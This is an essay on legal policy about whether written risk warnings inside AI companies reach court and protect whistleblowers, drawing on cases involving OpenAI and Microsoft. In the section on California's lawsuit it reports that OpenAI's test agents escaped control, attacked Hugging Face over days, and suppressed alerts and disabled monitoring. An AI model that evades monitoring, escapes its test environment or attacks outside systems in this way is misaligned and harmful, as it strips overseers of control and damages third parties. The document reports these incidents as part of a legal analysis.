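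The paper lists 15 objectives, nine of which require documents. Developers would register their most advanced models, record what each is for, assess its risks, have an outsider assess those risks too, explain how they plan to reduce them, and report how people use the model after release. They would also document their security, their computing resources and any procedure for shutting a model down.

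Two more objectives are meant to make those documents useful. The public would see redacted versions and the authorities would see everything, and courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors. The remaining four objectives are government AI institutes, labels on AI-generated content, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

Without the comparison, a developer could satisfy the law with a bland risk assessment that admits nothing. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge despite formal compliance procedures. A bland assessment is riskier for the developer if a victim's lawyers can put it beside three others that describe the danger and a way to reduce it. The jury would then have some idea of what a reasonable developer could have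 known, even if nobody at the defendant company had written a warning.

Comparing developers works less well if their lawyers all settle on the same bland wording. US negligence law partly remedies this, because following common practice is not a complete defence. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not having a working radio receiver on board, although tugs commonly lacked one.

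None of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues surveyed in February 2025 had given courts this power. The European Union had adopted six of the nine documentation requirements in full and the other three in part. Canada, the UK and the United States had none of the nine in force. A California law signed in September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, but it does not provide for comparison in court.

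The paper makes a more cautious claim than the 2023 post about how written warnings affect court cases. It keeps only *Grimshaw* as a precedent and says that companies "sometimes" lose such cases. Its evidence that companies suppress documents is weaker than it could have been, because it again relies on the FindLaw guide instead of Mehta's opinion on Google, published six months earlier.

Casper and colleagues respond to the objection that 15 requirements would be too burdensome by arguing that paperwork is generally much lighter than substantive regulation. They add that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the most demanding practices, such as risk assessments. Those commitments are reasonable evidence that the largest developers can manage the work of writing the documents, but they don't show how much the documents might hurt those developers in court.

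The other objection is that the records would lead to stricter regulation and wider liability. Casper and colleagues accept that this could happen, but say it would be because the information had persuaded people to act, and that a democratic society should not be protected from information about what it consumes. That is a good answer for legislators but a weaker one for juries, since Viscusi's mock jurors tended to award more against a company that had analysed a risk than against one that had not. Compulsory risk assessments would give every plaintiff such an analysis to show the jury, but they would also stop developers from gaining an advantage by not writing one.

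## Written warnings at AI companies

Until lawmakers require such records, a warning written inside an AI company has to reach court through ordinary discovery. Lawsuits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its investor Microsoft suggest that many internal messages do reach court.

### Slack messages and a scientist's warnings

Authors and news publishers are suing the two companies for training AI models on their work without permission. OpenAI withheld some emails and messages from Slack, a workplace chat service, claiming privilege. On 1 October 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang rejected most of those claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025).

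Favro's *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information*, a lawyer's account of the order, describes several kinds of message. Some were about technical problems with certain models and the risks they created. OpenAI said these contained legal advice, but Wang found that they were mostly conversations between employees. In another exchange, about "model safety and training", employees considered ignoring the lawyers. Privilege didn't cover those messages because nobody mentioned what the lawyers had advised. On its general counsel's instructions, OpenAI had also set up a Slack channel for legal questions. Wang reviewed the disputed messages one by one and found that several weren't privileged because they neither asked for legal advice nor gave any.

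She did let OpenAI withhold some passages that recorded legal advice. An AI researcher who wants her warning to be discoverable should therefore send it to someone who can fix the problem, not to the company's lawyer.

This was a copyright case, so the "risks" in these messages may have been legal. Other messages concerned Library Genesis, a pirate library, and OpenAI's deletion of data taken from it. But the same privilege rules would apply to a message about a model that might hurt someone.

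The most striking warnings came out on 17 September 2026, when most of a 92-page brief by the news publishers became public. It opens with two documents by Brent Hecht, Microsoft's director of applied science, one containing the phrase "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions" and the other "largest theft of labor in human history". *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’* (Katz, 2026) reports the first phrase as Hecht's own description of the copying, but *'The largest theft of labor in human history'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was predicting how people would come to see it. If Constantin is right, the phrase is a much weaker admission, because Hecht was predicting public anger rather than making the accusation himself.

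Hecht also suggested that the plan to scrape news made "a complete mockery of the idea of 'fair use'", according to an Ars Technica report that Moren (2026) quotes in *Unsealed documents show Microsoft, OpenAI executives all too aware of ethical concerns*. Both companies rely on fair use, a copyright exception. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were already "largely substitutive". The publishers argue that these messages show the companies knew their products would compete with journalism.

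Copyright owners don't have to prove that a copier knew it was breaking the law. But if the infringement was wilful, the most a US court can award in statutory damages rises from $30,000 to $150,000 per work. As with the Pinto, proof of knowledge may do more to increase damages than to establish liability. Turley's message could also help establish liability, because courts deciding whether a use is fair consider whether it harms the market for the original. The publishers have stronger evidence of that harm in Microsoft's own figures, which the company would probably have collected regardless of what its lawyers thought of Hecht's writing. The figures show that Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, cut the rate at which users clicked through to news sites by up to 94%.

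OpenAI says that training on published work is fair use. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, it adds that the court dismissed some of the publishers' claims in August 2026. One side selected the documents in the brief, but if the publishers are right about what they show, the warnings did not make either company change what it was doing.

### Murati's testimony

Internal discussions can also reach court through a witness. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, the jury heard recorded testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Murati said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. She said this was incorrect, and answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth. *Under Threat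 of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) mentions no written record of the exchange.

This supports the commenters who thought an engineer could simply testify, although Murati, like Copp at Ford, was senior enough to talk directly to the people in charge.

The same trial revealed two days of text messages between Altman and Murati from November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman. It also drew attention to the diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. This suggests that an engineer's private journal could become evidence.

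Peter Rahbar, an employment lawyer in New York, recommended discussing sensitive matters in person or by phone and deleting personal texts once or twice a year, according to Digital Today, a South Korean technology news site summarising a Business Insider article. Rahbar also warned that prompts typed into ChatGPT can be discoverable. AI tools that record and transcribe meetings create a similar problem. If a manager tells staff to raise dangers only in meetings and someone leaves transcription on, the transcript may be a fuller record than an email would have been.

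### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps on its own.) California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, served a subpoena in late September and sued on 16 November.

In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and could behave deceptively and destructively, but tested them in an environment it had not properly secured or supervised. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued its experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned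 that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. Bonta says OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had already escaped. If staff missed the signs, the state can argue that OpenAI's monitoring was poor, but if an engineer noticed them and wrote to her manager, it can argue that the company knew and carried on.

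The complaint's opening paragraphs, which set out the state's main allegations, rely on OpenAI's public statements about the dangers of AI, its admissions to investigators and a statement by current and former employees about a possible "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". They quote no such email, or any other internal message or staff warning. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If that is accurate, his lawyers had little internal correspondence to quote when they sued, though they can ask for more in discovery.

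In an earlier suit over harm to ChatGPT users, Florida's attorney general alleges that OpenAI and Altman disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company.

An internal warning could show what the company knew, which may matter more to California's public nuisance claim than to its claim under the state's unfair competition law. The state doesn't have to prove intent to win on misleading statements under the unfair competition law, although a judge can consider wilfulness when setting the penalty. California is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). Public nuisance law covers conduct that harms or endangers a community. In a nuisance case about lead paint, California courts required proof that manufacturers had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing that this was hazardous.

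OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He also said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, which is hard to reconcile with Bonta's account of the subpoenas, and no court has yet decided who is right.

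Bonta also uses OpenAI's recent publications against it. In October, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Both came after the attack, so they are better evidence that the danger continues than of what OpenAI knew in July. Bonta complains about OpenAI's lack of transparency as well, so saying nothing might not have kept the company out of court. A cautious company lawyer might still conclude that publishing less would be safer.

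### Can the company fire the person who wrote it?

A reader quoted Casper's post as saying that employees who face retaliation for documenting risks "will have grounds for legal recourse", and asked for the legal reasoning. The copy on the Effective Altruism Forum uses the more accurate "may" instead of "will".

Another commenter predicted that a company would defend itself by saying that it fired the engineer for breaking its communications policy, that the policy existed to prevent frivolous lawsuits, and that she had always been free to testify. This defense is a serious problem for Casper's advice because protection under whistleblower laws mostly depends on what an employee reports and to whom. The laws don't generally give her a right to email when her manager has told her to phone.

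California's SB 53, the 2025 law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans, also protects some whistleblowers. As signed, it covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to a manager, a colleague with authority to investigate, the state attorney general or a federal authority. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic" risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the threshold for such a risk as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

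Suppose a security researcher had told her manager in June 2026 that OpenAI's test environment was too weak. She might have struggled to show that she foresaw harm on that scale. She would have had a better argument if the weakness violated the company's published safety plan, which SB 53 requires large developers to follow. An engineer on a product team who noticed the same flaw might have had no protection under the law, because she wasn't responsible for that kind of risk. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing the group of eligible employees. OpenAI had opposed the law, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

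California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job and applies to reports made to a manager as well as to the government. But employees must reasonably believe that they are reporting a violation of the law, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

From August 2026, the European Union's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. Employees can use the company's internal reporting channel or go to the authorities, although an ordinary email to a manager may not count as using the channel. They can go public only in limited circumstances, for example if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the danger is imminent. These rules could help researchers in an AI company's Paris office, but usually not those in San Francisco.

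The United States had no federal whistleblower law written for AI employees when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed proposals for one in August 2026. They considered Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, the strongest. It would protect whistleblowers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company had broken no law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

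| Law or bill | Warning to a manager | Report to a regulator | Disclosure to a private outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Protects risk staff who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of SB 53 | Same conditions | No |
| California's general law | Protects reports of suspected illegality | Same condition | Generally no |
| EU rules | Protects reports of AI Act breaches through the internal channel | Protects reports of the same breaches | Only in limited circumstances |
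| Grassley's bill (proposed) | Would also protect reports of serious dangers that are legal | Same conditions | No |

Even an employee whose warning qualifies must connect it to her dismissal. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. They argue that hardly anyone could prove retaliation in such a case. A former engineer at Musk's xAI also says it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about its chatbot, Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. A court would have to decide whether xAI fired him because of those warnings.

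SB 53 makes this somewhat easier. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. A dated email helps because it shows that she raised the concern before the company found fault with her. One commenter on Casper's post argued that a record of warnings sent up the chain of command also makes it harder for a company to blame a disaster on a "rogue employee".

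### The three researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details.

The researchers dispute this. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that he took care to remove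 sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Nobody outside the dispute has enough information to settle it. Even if Korbak's account is entirely correct, SB 53 would not clearly protect what he told METR, because METR is neither a government body nor part of OpenAI. The company's invitation might help him argue that he had permission to share information, but that is different from a whistleblower's right to share it. If he had also raised the same concerns with a manager, the law might protect that message, but he would have to show that it contributed to his dismissal.

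Casper's advice does not cover this situation well. He tells employees to document dangers inside the company, and neither side says OpenAI fired the researchers for doing that. Written records could help either side, by showing that Balesni removed the sensitive details, as he says, or that the researchers shared something they shouldn't have. The three fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement. If they are right, colleagues may write down fewer concerns, even though the dispute was about information shared with outsiders.

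Employees have also faced financial pressure not to warn the public after leaving. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in equity because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

### Has any company adopted the policy?

No leading AI company appears to have published the kind of documentation policy Casper asked for. In 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, but it covers how employees report suspected wrongdoing and does not require them to put everyday arguments about risk in writing. Companies also publish safety plans and risk reports, but these usually give the company's conclusion, while a victim's lawyers would want to see messages from engineers who disagreed with it.

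SB 53 comes closer in one respect. Large developers must give the employees it covers an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers and breaches of the law, and must update the person who reported each month on the investigation. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors, except anyone accused of wrongdoing in a report. A company would then find it hard to argue that a warning never got past a junior manager. But if the report is anonymous, a victim's lawyers can't learn from it which engineer to question.
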